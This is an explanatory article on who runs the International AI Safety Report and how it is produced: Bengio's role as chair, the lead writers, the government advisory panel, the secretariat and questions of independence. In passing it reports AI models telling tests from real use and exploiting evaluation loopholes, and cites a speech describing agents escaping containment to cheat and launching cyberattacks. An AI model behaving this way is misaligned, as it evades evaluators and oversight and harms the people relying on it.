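# Who leads the International AI Safety Report

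## What is the International AI Safety Report, and who asked for it?

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of the science on general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. It covers what these systems can do, what risks they pose and how to manage those risks. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has chaired every edition so far.

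Mila, the Montreal AI institute that Bengio founded, said in *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) that the Report was inspired by those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The panel is the UN body that reviews climate science for governments.

### The Bletchley mandate

The Report began at the AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, the countries attending agreed the Bletchley Declaration, which committed them to building a shared scientific understanding of the risks of "frontier AI", the usual term at the time for the most capable models. On the second day, the UK, as chair of the summit, set out the plan for a report in a short statement, *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). According to the statement, the countries represented had agreed to support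 the development of an "international, independent and inclusive" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. The statement ends with a list of the European Union and 29 countries, including China and the United States.

The governments agreed only to support a report and send representatives to an Expert Advisory Panel. They promised no money in the statement and did not commit to acting on the findings. The writers were to summarise the best existing research, identify priorities for new research, make no policy or regulatory recommendations, and publish before the next summit.

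The UK alone commissioned Bengio to chair the Report and undertook to set up the secretariat, the staff who organise the work. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) names the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology as the commissioning body. It also describes the Report as the UK's initiative, which all the countries present "welcomed". That wording suggests that the UK proposed the Report and the other countries agreed to it.

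Later descriptions of the Report's origin differ depending on which of these acts they refer to. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the series "mandated by the nations attending" the summit. The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, in *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, told the press that the UK government had commissioned it. Both are true, because thirty signatories backed the project politically, and the UK government chose the person to run it and supplied the staff. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the web page for the first full edition, gives both facts, though its "30 nations" counts the EU as a nation.

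The UK commissioned the report, the Crown owns the copyright in every edition, and the 2026 edition directs enquiries to an address at the UK department. But Bengio wrote in the 2024 and 2025 forewords that the UK had agreed to give the scientists writing the report complete independence.

### The editions so far

The "State of the Science" report was published under different titles. An interim version came out in May 2024 as Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024). The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), kept the longer title as a subtitle, and the shorter one is still in use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) produced the second edition a year later.

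Two Key Updates, short reports on particular subjects, were published between the two full editions. In the foreword to *International AI Safety Report First Key Update*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) explained that they were publishing updates because AI changes too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) followed a month later.

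| Date | Publication | Contributors | Main subject | Timed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Interim report | 75 experts | Capabilities, risks, technical remedies | AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 |
| January 2025 | First full report | 96 experts | The same, in more depth | AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 |
| October 2025 | First Key Update | – | Capabilities and what they imply for risks | – |
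| November 2025 | Second Key Update | – | Technical safeguards and risk management | – |
| 3 February 2026 | Second edition | Over 100 experts | Capabilities, emerging risks, risk management | AI Impact Summit, India, February 2026 |

The figure of 96 comes from the first full report, and the UK government rounds it up to 100 on its web page. The exact date of the second edition comes from the press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

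### What each edition concluded

Contributors to the interim report disagreed about how fast AI would advance, and they left the disagreement unresolved. Some thought a slowdown was by far the most likely course, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or even likely. Bengio and the other contributors attributed many disagreements about large-scale risks, such as AI-enabled biological attacks or society losing control of AI, to different expectations about the pace of progress and what society would do to limit the danger. They did agree that every available technical method for reducing the risks had limitations.

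The January 2025 International AI Safety Report sorts the risks into three groups. Malicious use means people using AI to do harm, for instance through scams, fake intimate images, cyberattacks or help with biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions are harms that no user intends, such as false medical advice or biased output. This group also includes the hypothetical case of loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Systemic risks come from the wide deployment of AI across society, such as job losses and dependence on a handful of companies.

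The experts regarded some of these harms, including scams and privacy violations, as already well established. They broadly agreed that AI at the time lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control. Their views on whether it would occur within the following several years ranged from implausible to likely.

The 2025 report was out of date before it was published, because writing had stopped on 5 December 2024 and OpenAI shared early test results for a new model, o3, in the weeks before publication. Bengio added a note at the front saying that o3 had done significantly better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning. On one of these tests, it had achieved a result that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. Bengio took this as evidence that the pace of progress might stay high or even increase,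 and asked readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the risk assessments were written. He also noted that nothing was yet public about how o3 performed on real, open-ended work.

The Key Updates covered the rest of 2025. In the first, Bengio and colleagues reported that the best models had reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad questions and could solve over 60% of a standard set of real software problems, up from about 40% in late 2024. Success rates on more realistic workplace tasks remained low. In the second, they described developers layering several safeguards because each of them can fail. Sophisticated attackers given ten attempts still got past the safeguards about half the time.

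Three findings from the second edition of February 2026 stand out:

- **Uneven capabilities.** Bengio and colleagues call AI performance "jagged". Leading systems could answer expert-level science questions and still stumble over counting the objects in a picture or recovering from a small error in a long task.
- **Models that tell tests from real use.** It had become more common for models to distinguish a test from real deployment and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss a dangerous capability before release. This is a firmer statement than the one in the first Key Update, whose writers had pointed to a small number of studies, mostly in laboratory settings.
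- **Mostly voluntary risk management.** Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, documents in which a developer sets out how it plans to manage risks as its models improve. Only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn such practices into legal requirements.

The International AI Safety Report was more cautious about jobs. Early evidence showed no effect on overall employment, but there were some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

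### The evidence dilemma

Both full editions focus on what the writers call the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities can change within months, while evidence about their effects takes much longer to collect and assess. Governments that act early, on thin evidence, may get stuck with measures that turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for firm evidence may leave society unprepared. Bengio and the other contributors warned in 2025 that if capabilities leap suddenly, it may even be too late to mitigate the risk.

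In 2025, for example, several developers tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in making biological weapons. They released the models with additional safeguards. Nobody had shown that the models were dangerous in this way, and Bengio and colleagues still found it difficult to assess how much the material obstacles to making a weapon hold people back. It is therefore unclear whether the safeguards were needed, but a developer who had waited to find out would have gone without them in the meantime.

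The 2025 report describes two partial solutions to the lack of evidence about AI risks. Some risk management frameworks have developers set specific protective measures in advance that take effect when new evidence of a risk appears. Others require developers to provide evidence of safety before releasing a model. When evidence is missing, the first approach leaves the public exposed to possible harm and the second delays the developer's release, so choosing between them is a political decision as well as a technical one.

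The UN Scientific Panel, a separate body created in 2025, described almost the same problem as the Report in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Bengio also co-chairs that panel, so the agreement is hardly independent.

### Why the Report recommends no policies

The International AI Safety Report does not recommend which side of the dilemma a government should choose. The 2023 statement ruled out policy and regulatory recommendations, and both full editions repeat that rule. The UK gave no reason for it at the time, beyond saying that the Report should inform domestic and international policy. A likely reason is that governments as far apart on regulation as China, the United States and the EU could hardly have backed recommendations on what to enact.

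The rule lets the writers judge whether a safeguard works, but not tell a government to require it. A heading in the 2026 executive summary says, in effect, that layering several approaches makes risk management more robust, and a minister could easily read that as advice. The emphasis on the evidence dilemma also leans a little towards policy, since anyone who accepts the dilemma will find it harder to treat waiting as the safe default, though the writers also consider the drawbacks of acting early.

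### A narrower scope in 2026

Bengio and the writers restricted the second (2026) edition of the Report to "emerging risks", which they define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The 2025 edition had sections on bias, environmental risks, privacy and copyright. The 2026 edition dropped those subjects, along with the separate sections on market concentration and the gap between countries in AI research. It added a section on risks to human autonomy, such as people's tendency to trust AI output without checking it.

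Bengio and colleagues give two reasons for narrowing the Report's scope, a change that followed what Bengio calls extensive consultation. The first is that the evidence dilemma is most acute where scientific understanding is weakest, so a careful review is most useful there. The second is that other bodies, particularly the UN Scientific Panel, were taking on the broader effects of AI. They also cite the Bletchley Declaration, whose signatories singled out frontier AI as a source of particular safety risks. In that respect, the change brings the Report closer to its original mandate, which was to cover frontier AI. But the same signatories also recognised concerns about human rights, fairness and privacy.

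The word "emerging" can be misleading, because some of the risks that remain are already causing documented harm. The 2026 edition still covers scams and non-consensual intimate images, which the 2025 edition listed as established harms alongside bias and privacy violations, so newness cannot have been the only criterion for keeping a harm.

### How fast an edition ages

The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025, and one of its headline findings shows how outdated such a review can become within a year. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human oversight, could reliably complete (in 80% of attempts) some coding tasks that would take a human programmer about half an hour. At a 50% success rate, the figure was just over two hours. The length of tasks agents could complete had been doubling about every seven months, and they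 calculated that, if this continued, agents would be handling tasks of several days by 2030.

The numbers had already changed a month after publication. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems using this same measure. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at around 12 hours with 50% success. The margin of error was very wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had too few long tasks to be more exact.

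On 20 November 2026, METR published new results in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal (2026), crediting the news site The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models could finish was doubling every 3.6 months. Faisal does not state the success rate. If it is the 50% that Cotra used, the result should be compared with the two-hour figure in the Report, and the increase is roughly twentyfold.

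The finding that capabilities are uneven has held up better. METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI, a task whose answers a computer can't check, and its staff judged none of the results useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

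## What does the chair decide, and who writes the report?

The Chair makes the final decisions on what the Report covers, who writes it and what it says. These powers come from the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, a short set of "principles and procedures" published on 1 February 2024, three months after the Bletchley Park summit.

### The rules of February 2024

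Under the procedures, the Chair has "final decision-making authority" over the Report's scope, the membership of the writing group, and the content, including the final wording. The Chair also appoints the senior advisers, established researchers who give the writers direction, advice and support. The secretariat handles recruitment and may suggest names to the Chair.

The same document requires reports to draw on experts with a breadth of views, weigh evidence impartially, make clear where experts agree and why they disagree, and stay neutral on policy. But it contains no means of enforcing these duties, and no rules for choosing or removing a Chair or limiting the Chair's term. In early 2025 the UK government announced that Bengio would stay on as Chair for that year, as part of an arrangement with the participating countries.

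The Report is modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which also inspired these principles, according to the UK government. The two differ most in how the final text is approved. In the IPCC, government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line, whereas Bengio can settle a disputed sentence himself.

The rules on the Chair's powers applied only to the first two publications, the interim report and the first full one. The drafters wanted the rules reviewed and updated before any further report, but it is unclear whether that happened. As of October 2025, the UK government's web page for the procedures showed only one change since February 2024, a new list of panel members in July 2025. It still presented the 2024 document as the guide to how the Report works, although the second edition was already in preparation. A revision may have appeared since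 on the Report's own website, which now carries all its publications.

In practice, the Chair's role in the 2026 edition was much the same. Stephen Clare, one of its two lead writers, described it in *Inside The Second International AI Safety Report* (2026), an episode of The AI Policy Podcast from the Washington think tank CSIS. He said the independent writing team, "and ultimately" Bengio, decided the content. Bengio also chose the senior advisers. The 2026 edition puts more weight on the team, which "jointly had full discretion" under the Chair's leadership. The two accounts differ only if the Chair and the writers disagree, in which case the 2024 procedures favour the Chair.

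### Bengio's own views

Bengio also sits on the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board and co-chairs the UN Scientific Panel. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit working on AI that is safe by design, and the Report has listed it among his affiliations since October 2025. The Report assesses technical safeguards, so he now oversees the review of a field in which his own organisation is pursuing a particular approach. This is common in science, because the people best able to judge a field usually work in it, but it gives readers a reason to check how the Report treats rival approaches.

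Bengio is also a prominent campaigner. On 23 September 2026 he addressed the UN Security Council, in a speech he published as *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*. He told the Council that AI agents had recently escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and had launched coordinated cyberattacks, and he called the dangers "real and imminent". He wanted governments to license frontier AI, as they do medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, and to require its developers to carry liability insurance. Developers would also have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and to deploy. He said that no company or country should develop AI that could cause large-scale harm.

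He did not mention the Report in the speech, but he took a side on whether developers should have to provide evidence of safety before release, a question the Report leaves open.

The neutrality rule does not forbid this, since it applies to the reports and not to the people who write them. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), a blog post about the interim report, Bengio noted that the report made no policy recommendations, "as requested", which sounds more like a condition of the job than his own preference. A reader who opposes licensing could still doubt that someone with such firm views can oversee a neutral review.

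It is somewhat reassuring that the 2025 edition leaves the experts' disagreement about loss of control unresolved, although Bengio himself treats loss of control as a serious threat. The interim report came closer to advocacy. In its conclusion, Bengio and the other contributors invoked the precautionary principle, which they took to imply "an urgent need to broker consensus" and to put resources into addressing the risks.

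The disclaimer at the front of each publication is meant to separate the Report from its Chair. In 2024 and January 2025, it said that the report "does not represent" the views of the Chair, any individual writer or adviser, or the governments that supported it. The First Key Update of October 2025 kept this wording. In the Second Key Update a month later, Bengio and colleagues changed it to "does not necessarily represent", which the 2026 edition also uses. The old wording was hard to take literally, because Bengio had the final say on the text and presumably agreed with much of it. All the versions add that the Chair has ultimate responsibility for the Report.

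### The lead writers

Other people direct the drafting under Bengio, and they changed in 2025. The numbers below come from the contributor lists.

| Publication | Leaders of the drafting | Other writers | Senior advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | Sören Mindermann, Daniel Privitera | 15 | 26 |
| First full report, January 2025 | Sören Mindermann, Daniel Privitera | 28 | 32 |
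| First Key Update, October 2025 | Stephen Clare, Carina Prunkl | 16 | 23 |
| Second Key Update, November 2025 | Stephen Clare, Carina Prunkl | 11 | 23 |
| Second edition, February 2026 | Stephen Clare, Carina Prunkl | 31 | 24 |

Mindermann, a machine learning researcher at Mila, was scientific lead for the first two publications. The 2025 edition directs questions about its content to the scientific lead. Privitera, who was lead writer, works at the KIRA Center, which Tech Policy Press describes as an independent think tank in Berlin.

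Both men stayed on during planning for the second edition, from February to July 2025. The 2026 edition lists them as advisers to the Chair for that period and as consultants to the team afterwards. But the Key Updates call each of them "Interim Lead 2026", which suggests that they ran the project until Clare and Prunkl took over.

Clare's background is in policy. According to GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, he studied international cooperation and conflict risks at a Canadian think tank before overseeing research at GovAI, and he has also worked at the United Nations. Prunkl is a researcher at Inria, France's national research institute for computer science. Both have presented the report's findings in public, Clare at CSIS and Prunkl on the Future of Life Institute Podcast, run by a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

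The 2026 edition also has three chapter leads, a new role. Maksym Andriushchenko works at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, a German centre for machine learning research, and Ben Bucknall is at the University of Oxford. Malcolm Murray works at SaferAI, a French non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk. All three had been ordinary members of the writing group for the Key Updates. Below them are four "core writers" and 24 other members of the writing group.

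Clare said on the podcast that he and all the other writers have contracts with Mila, the institute that Bengio founded. The UK government therefore does not employ them, which supports the claim that they are independent of it. The contracts also make them more dependent on the Chair, who already decides who is in the group.

### How a draft becomes the final text

Individual researchers lead particular sections. According to the MIT Media Lab, Tobin South led the privacy sections of the 2025 edition and Shayne Longpre led the copyright section. Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT, led the technical safeguards section of the 2026 edition.

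Bengio and colleagues describe two rounds of review for the 2026 edition. Outside specialists first comment on early drafts of the sections they know about. Clare said the writers pick many of these specialists. The team then sends a full draft to the Expert Advisory Panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil society organisations. The writers, chapter leads, lead writers and Chair adopt the comments they think appropriate. Clare estimated that hundreds of people had reviewed the document.

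Casper said on the podcast that the organisers had deliberately left the writers free to reject feedback from industry and governments, but that the writers had to act on feedback from some of the Report's own chairs and advisers. In one case, a "very prominent AI organization" disliked a paragraph and failed to get it changed. Casper did not name the organisation or say what the paragraph was about.

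Companies had no part in the interim report. Bengio explained in a closing note that he had excluded them to avoid conflicts of interest, but would invite them to submit evidence for the next edition because they did much of the relevant research. Fourteen companies reviewed the 2025 edition, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Eighteen reviewed the 2026 edition, including OpenAI for the first time. Zhipu, a Chinese developer that had reviewed the 2025 edition, was no longer listed, and no other major Chinese developer took its place.

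The evidence indicates that companies could propose changes to the 2025 edition but had no power to impose them. In its foreword, Bengio thanked the industry and civil society reviewers for feedback that had made the report more comprehensive. Such feedback is a form of influence, so the UK government's statement that there was "no industry or government influence over the content" is too strong.

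### The range of views

The procedures require a breadth of views, and the contributors include people who disagree sharply about AI. Two of the senior advisers, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, are among the best-known scientists warning that advanced AI could be catastrophic for humanity. Another adviser, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University, doubts much of their argument, as does Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the book *AI Snake Oil* with Narayanan and has been in the writing group for both full editions.

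Kapoor led the 2025 edition's section on open models, which anyone can download and modify, as Ali (2025) reported in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*. Kapoor argued there that an open model's danger should be measured by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what existing technology already makes possible. He gave the example of a 2023 MIT class that showed how a language model could help someone make a bioweapon, and said that all the information involved was also on Wikipedia.

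In the same interview, Kapoor complained that the debate about AI safety had shifted from evidence to "speculation and existential risks". But he valued the Report for bringing together people with "wildly different opinions", and thought it was useful even to set out where they disagree, since those areas often need more research. He then rejoined the writing group for 2026.

The group around the Chair has closer ties. In 2023 Bengio, Hinton, Mindermann and others published *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, which warned of large-scale harm from AI, including loss of control. Dawn Song, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, who all became senior advisers, were co-authors. Many of the same people worked on the *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a document on priorities for AI safety research. Bengio, Russell, Song and Zhang were on its planning committee, and Mindermann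 and Casper helped to coordinate the writing.

These connections don't show that anyone slanted the Report. Bengio needed experts he trusted, and at Bletchley the first deadline was only about half a year away. But the best-known sceptics have served as advisers or section writers, and neither Narayanan nor Kapoor has directed the overall drafting. The disclaimer also means that being listed doesn't prove that someone agrees with the text. Hinton and Narayanan both advised on the 2026 edition, and each may reject parts of it.

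Changes in scope also affect who takes part. When Bengio and the writers narrowed the second edition, they dropped the sections that South and Longpre had led. Neither was in the writing group for 2026, though South commented on drafts as an informal reviewer. Of the 28 researchers who wrote the 2025 edition under Mindermann and Privitera, 13 came back as writers. Some of that turnover is probably ordinary, since academics have other work, but a Chair who controls both the scope and the appointments can change the mix of views by changing which topics the report covers.

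### Contributors' interests

According to the procedures, reports should be transparent about "the interests of those contributing to outputs", but the document does not specify how. The contributor lists give each writer's and adviser's name and affiliation, but no individual declarations of funding, shareholdings or paid advice to companies.

A few entries have a note about a later job. The interim report lists Paul Christiano as a senior adviser who contributed before joining the US AI Safety Institute, and Pascale Fung as one who contributed before joining Meta. Christiano is not on the 2025 list, but Fung is, with the same note, although she had taken the job at Meta by May 2024. She is presumably credited in the later edition for her work on the earlier one. The notes don't include when each person stopped contributing or whether talks about the new job had begun by then.

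The Report gives readers more information about its sources' ties to AI companies than about its informal reviewers' ties. In the reference lists, an asterisk marks works that come largely from AI companies, so a reader can see when a finding about a model rests on research by its developer. There is no such mark for people, and the 2026 edition names about 70 informal reviewers without giving their affiliations. Among them are Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google. A reader who doesn't recognise their names could take them for independent academics.

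Some of the outside review was also less external than it looks. At least five of the civil society organisations that reviewed the 2026 edition had staff among its writers or senior advisers: SaferAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Alan Turing Institute and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Readers can find this overlap by comparing the lists, but the writers' contracts with Mila are harder to discover because the contributor list describes Clare only as "Independent".

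## What do the advisory panel and the secretariat do?

Governments comment on drafts of the Report through the Expert Advisory Panel, and the secretariat organises the work. Both can influence what Bengio publishes, but they cannot overrule him.

### Who sits on the panel

Under the procedures, each country present at the Bletchley Park summit nominates one member of the advisory panel. The EU and the UN have each had a member from the start. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, gained one for the January 2025 edition. Landi (2024), in *International expert panel for AI Safety report unveiled*, counted 32 members when the UK announced the panel on 1 February 2024.

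| Edition | Countries | Organisations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | 30 | EU, UN | 32 |
| First full report, January 2025 | 30 | EU, OECD, UN | 33 |
| Second edition, February 2026 | 29 | EU, OECD, UN | 32 |

The United States is the country missing in 2026. It left the list late, since *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) still gave the total as 30 countries in November 2025.

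The press release for the second edition, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, refers to panel representatives from "over 30 countries and international organisations". The total exceeds 30 only because it includes the three organisations, but someone reading quickly could easily take it to mean more than 30 countries. Bengio and colleagues give the exact breakdown on Bengio's website.

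No country has joined since 2024, although the procedures call for a review of the membership after each AI Safety Summit. Africa has three seats (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda), and so does Latin America (Brazil, Chile and Mexico).

Governments have chosen both officials and academics for the panel. The UK government published a list of members and their job titles on 4 July 2025, when two of the 33 seats were vacant. Judging by the titles, about 20 of the 31 members worked for a government, a public agency or an intergovernmental body. Juha Heikkilä, the EU's member, is an adviser at the European AI Office, and Denise Wong is a senior official at Singapore's media and technology regulator. The US member at the time, Abby Warren, was a lawyer at the Department of Commerce. Other governments chose academics, including China (Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences) and India (Balaraman Ravindran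 of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras).

Australia's seat was one of the two vacancies. It later went to Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency, according to the Australian government.

Japan nominated Hiroaki Kitano, the chief technology officer of Sony. He was already on the panel in 2024, when Bengio excluded companies from the interim report. Any conflict of interest may have been small, since Kitano sat on the panel as Japan's nominee and Sony is not among the leading developers of general-purpose AI. But the exclusion of industry was less complete than Bengio's note on the interim report suggests.

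### What members do with a draft

The panel must meet at least twice during the preparation of each report, with the Chair presiding. Members use the meetings to give feedback on drafts. The UK government also expects them to promote the findings in their own countries.

In the foreword to the interim report, Bengio thanked the panel for "initially shaping the report's scope" and later commenting on the full draft. The Second Key Update and the 2026 edition describe a smaller role, stating that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and does not endorse any policy or regulatory approach. The contributor pages of the interim report and the January 2025 edition have no such statement.

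The 2026 edition also leaves out the members' names, which the two earlier reports printed beside their countries. Readers have to look them up on the Report's website. Both changes associate governments less closely with the text, which may make it easier for a government that dislikes parts of the Report to stay on the panel.

It is also unclear how far a member speaks for a government. The UK government calls the members "nominated representatives", but a professor nominated by a ministry may be giving only a professional opinion. If Yi Zeng doesn't object to a sentence, that doesn't mean the Chinese government agrees with it.

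### How a disputed sentence reaches print

Suppose a draft states that AI models already give novices meaningful help in making biological weapons, and one member thinks the evidence is too weak.

The member raises the objection at a panel meeting or in comments on the draft. The secretariat collects it along with the other members' comments and coordinates the edits. Bengio and the secretariat then have to look for a version the whole panel can accept. They might change "give" to "may give", or add studies with contrary findings. They could also describe the disagreement in the text, which the procedures require where experts differ.

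If the panel still can't agree after its meetings, Bengio decides, and he may leave the disputed sentence unchanged. The members then receive a near-final version of the report, and the procedures entitle a member who still objects at that stage to a published dissent in a footnote or an appendix.

The panel never votes, so the number of members who object makes no formal difference. Still, the right to a published dissent gives members some bargaining power. The Report's standing depends partly on its international backing, and a page of objections from governments' nominees would damage that standing, so Bengio has a reason to compromise before he decides.

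The procedures don't limit the length of a dissent or specify whether the writers may reply to it. According to the UK government, the panel and the Chair agreed on these procedures together, so the nominees accepted the limits on their own power.

### Ireland's objections in 2024

A page headed "Differing views" near the end of the interim report has two entries, both from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's member, who then worked at the research funder Science Foundation Ireland.

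His first objection was that the tone was "excessively negative". He accepted that the interim report described the future of AI as undecided, but he thought the language could make readers think the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did. Policymakers might then take the report less seriously.

In his second entry, he asked for future editions to assess how generative AI affects education, democratic processes and the supply of information, and to cover regulatory approaches as well as technical remedies. He also wanted them to explain how human rights assessments could reduce risks before anyone builds or deploys a system. He called the lack of this a significant omission.

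Seoighe objected to the tone and the scope, on which Bengio has the final say, and neither entry disputes a scientific finding. The Report later moved away from what Seoighe had asked for on human rights. The 2025 contents list has no section on human rights assessments, and in 2026 Bengio and colleagues presented the Report as a complement to other bodies' work on human rights and fairness. The 2026 edition's sections on influence and manipulation and on human autonomy do overlap with Seoighe's concern about democratic processes. He was still Ireland's member in July 2025.

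The page includes no dissent from the other 31 members. Some of them probably agreed with the text, and others may have settled for a change in wording or preferred not to object in public. The contributors openly disagreed about the pace of progress, so the lack of other dissents is poor evidence of consensus.

The tables of contents of the 2025 and 2026 editions list no page of differing views. This suggests that no member asked for such an appendix, but the procedures also allow dissents in footnotes, which a table of contents would not show.

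### How the IPCC does it

The IPCC's line-by-line approval gives governments much more power over the summary for policymakers. Their delegates go through the draft with the scientists who wrote it until they reach agreement. The scientists can resist wording that contradicts the underlying science, but a delegation can hold up a sentence it dislikes until the meeting rewords or drops it.

With that power, Ireland could have held up the interim report's bleaker passages until Bengio softened them, but under the Report's procedures, Seoighe got two entries on a page near the back.

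The IPCC's method makes it harder for governments to dispute the science later, because their own delegates have accepted every line of the summary. No government has accepted the International AI Safety Report in this way, and a minister who dislikes a finding can point to the disclaimer at the front.

In return, Bengio can work quickly, and no single government can weaken a finding. He published the interim report about six months after the UK commissioned it. Delegates from 30 countries, including China and the United States, probably could not have agreed on every line of a summary of AI risks in that time. A long negotiation would also leave the text further out of date.

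The IPCC, however, is more open about its reviews and publishes reviewers' comments together with the authors' replies. The Report's procedures call for an open process, with exceptions for government confidentiality and security classification, but don't require anyone to publish drafts or comments. An outsider therefore can't easily trace how a government's comment changed a paragraph.

### What the secretariat does

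The secretariat works with the governments concerned to form the panel, arranges its meetings and collects its comments. It also helps Bengio recruit writers and is responsible for the report's quality and for publishing it on time.

Two of the secretariat's tasks can influence the report's content. It coordinates the edits that follow the panel's feedback, so its staff act as intermediaries between the governments that object and the researchers who write. Summarizing 30 sets of comments inevitably makes some objections look more important than others. The secretariat also advises Bengio on making the report suitable for policymakers, which can mean cutting jargon but can also affect which findings go first and how strongly the writers express them.

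The interim report named one staff member, Benjamin Prud'homme at Mila, and none at the AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that hosts the secretariat. The January 2025 edition lists eight people at AISI and two at Mila. The 2026 edition lists nine and five, so Mila's share rose from a fifth to more than a third. Three of the eight at AISI stayed on for the second edition, as did both at Mila. The lists give no job titles or working hours, so they are only a rough guide to who does the work. But the writers' contracts are also with Mila, and Mila now seems to handle more of the project than before.

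The founding documents give no budget. The UK presumably pays the AISI staff, because they work for a government body. It is less clear who pays for the Mila staff and the writers' contracts. This matters for the Report's independence, since UK money could reach the writers through Mila.

AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Prime Minister Andy Burnham merged with the business and trade department in July 2026, according to Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026). The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report on AI safety, calls the new department the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. AISI's website still listed it under the old department at the end of November, when its directors published their *Letter to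 Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). AISI most likely moved with the rest of the department and hasn't updated the page.

### Can a report hosted by a government be independent?

The UK promised the writers complete independence, and each edition states that they had full discretion over the content. The UK government also claimed that the 2025 edition was free of outside influence. That overstates its independence from governments as well as from companies, because governments nominate a panel to comment on the drafts. Governments can influence the text this way, but they cannot dictate it.

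The UK has more ways to influence the Report than any other government. It commissioned the Report, employs most of the named secretariat staff, and has a seat on the panel. In July 2025 that seat belonged to Chris Johnson, chief scientific adviser at the department that then contained AISI, so any comment from him would have gone to a secretariat staffed largely by his own department.

AISI has also commented on the Report as a reviewer. The interim report lists it among five UK-based organisations thanked for support, comments and feedback. AISI studies the same risks that the Report reviews, so its advice was probably useful, but it was commenting on the text while also helping to run the review.

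AISI is also close to politics. Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI until the end of September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She is now the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce.

A UK minister has written or co-written a foreword to each of the Report's three main publications, alongside ministers from South Korea, France and India, which hosted the summits where the UK presented the publications. Some of these forewords contain policy views, which the Report's own writers may not express. In the 2026 edition, for instance, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, calls fair access to computing power and data "essential". The forewords are signed and separate from the findings, so they do little harm to the science,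 but they make a neutral report look more like a government publication.

The UK publishes the Report under the Open Government Licence, which allows anyone to copy, adapt and republish the text. Crown ownership therefore wouldn't let the government withdraw an inconvenient edition from circulation once it was published.

The best evidence for independence comes from Stephen Casper, one of the writers, who says they were free to reject governments' feedback. He isn't neutral, but he was in a position to know. The dissent page is also evidence, because it shows that Bengio kept a tone that a government's nominee had criticised and printed the criticism. But that nominee was Irish, and the UK, not Ireland, hosts the secretariat. A finding that embarrassed the UK government would be a better test, and neither Casper's account nor the dissent page provides one.

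The UK's strongest influence may come from its ability to end its support, which it could do without editing any of the text. People who depend on a host may avoid annoying it even if it never asks them to. There is no sign in the published record that this has happened, but self-censorship would be hard to detect from outside.

### The search for a permanent home

The secretariat's original instructions included exploring how to continue the Report after 2024. By early 2025, the UK had agreed with the participating countries to provide the secretariat until they found "a suitable long-term international home". The UK named Bengio as Chair for 2025 only, a term that covered most of the work on the second edition.

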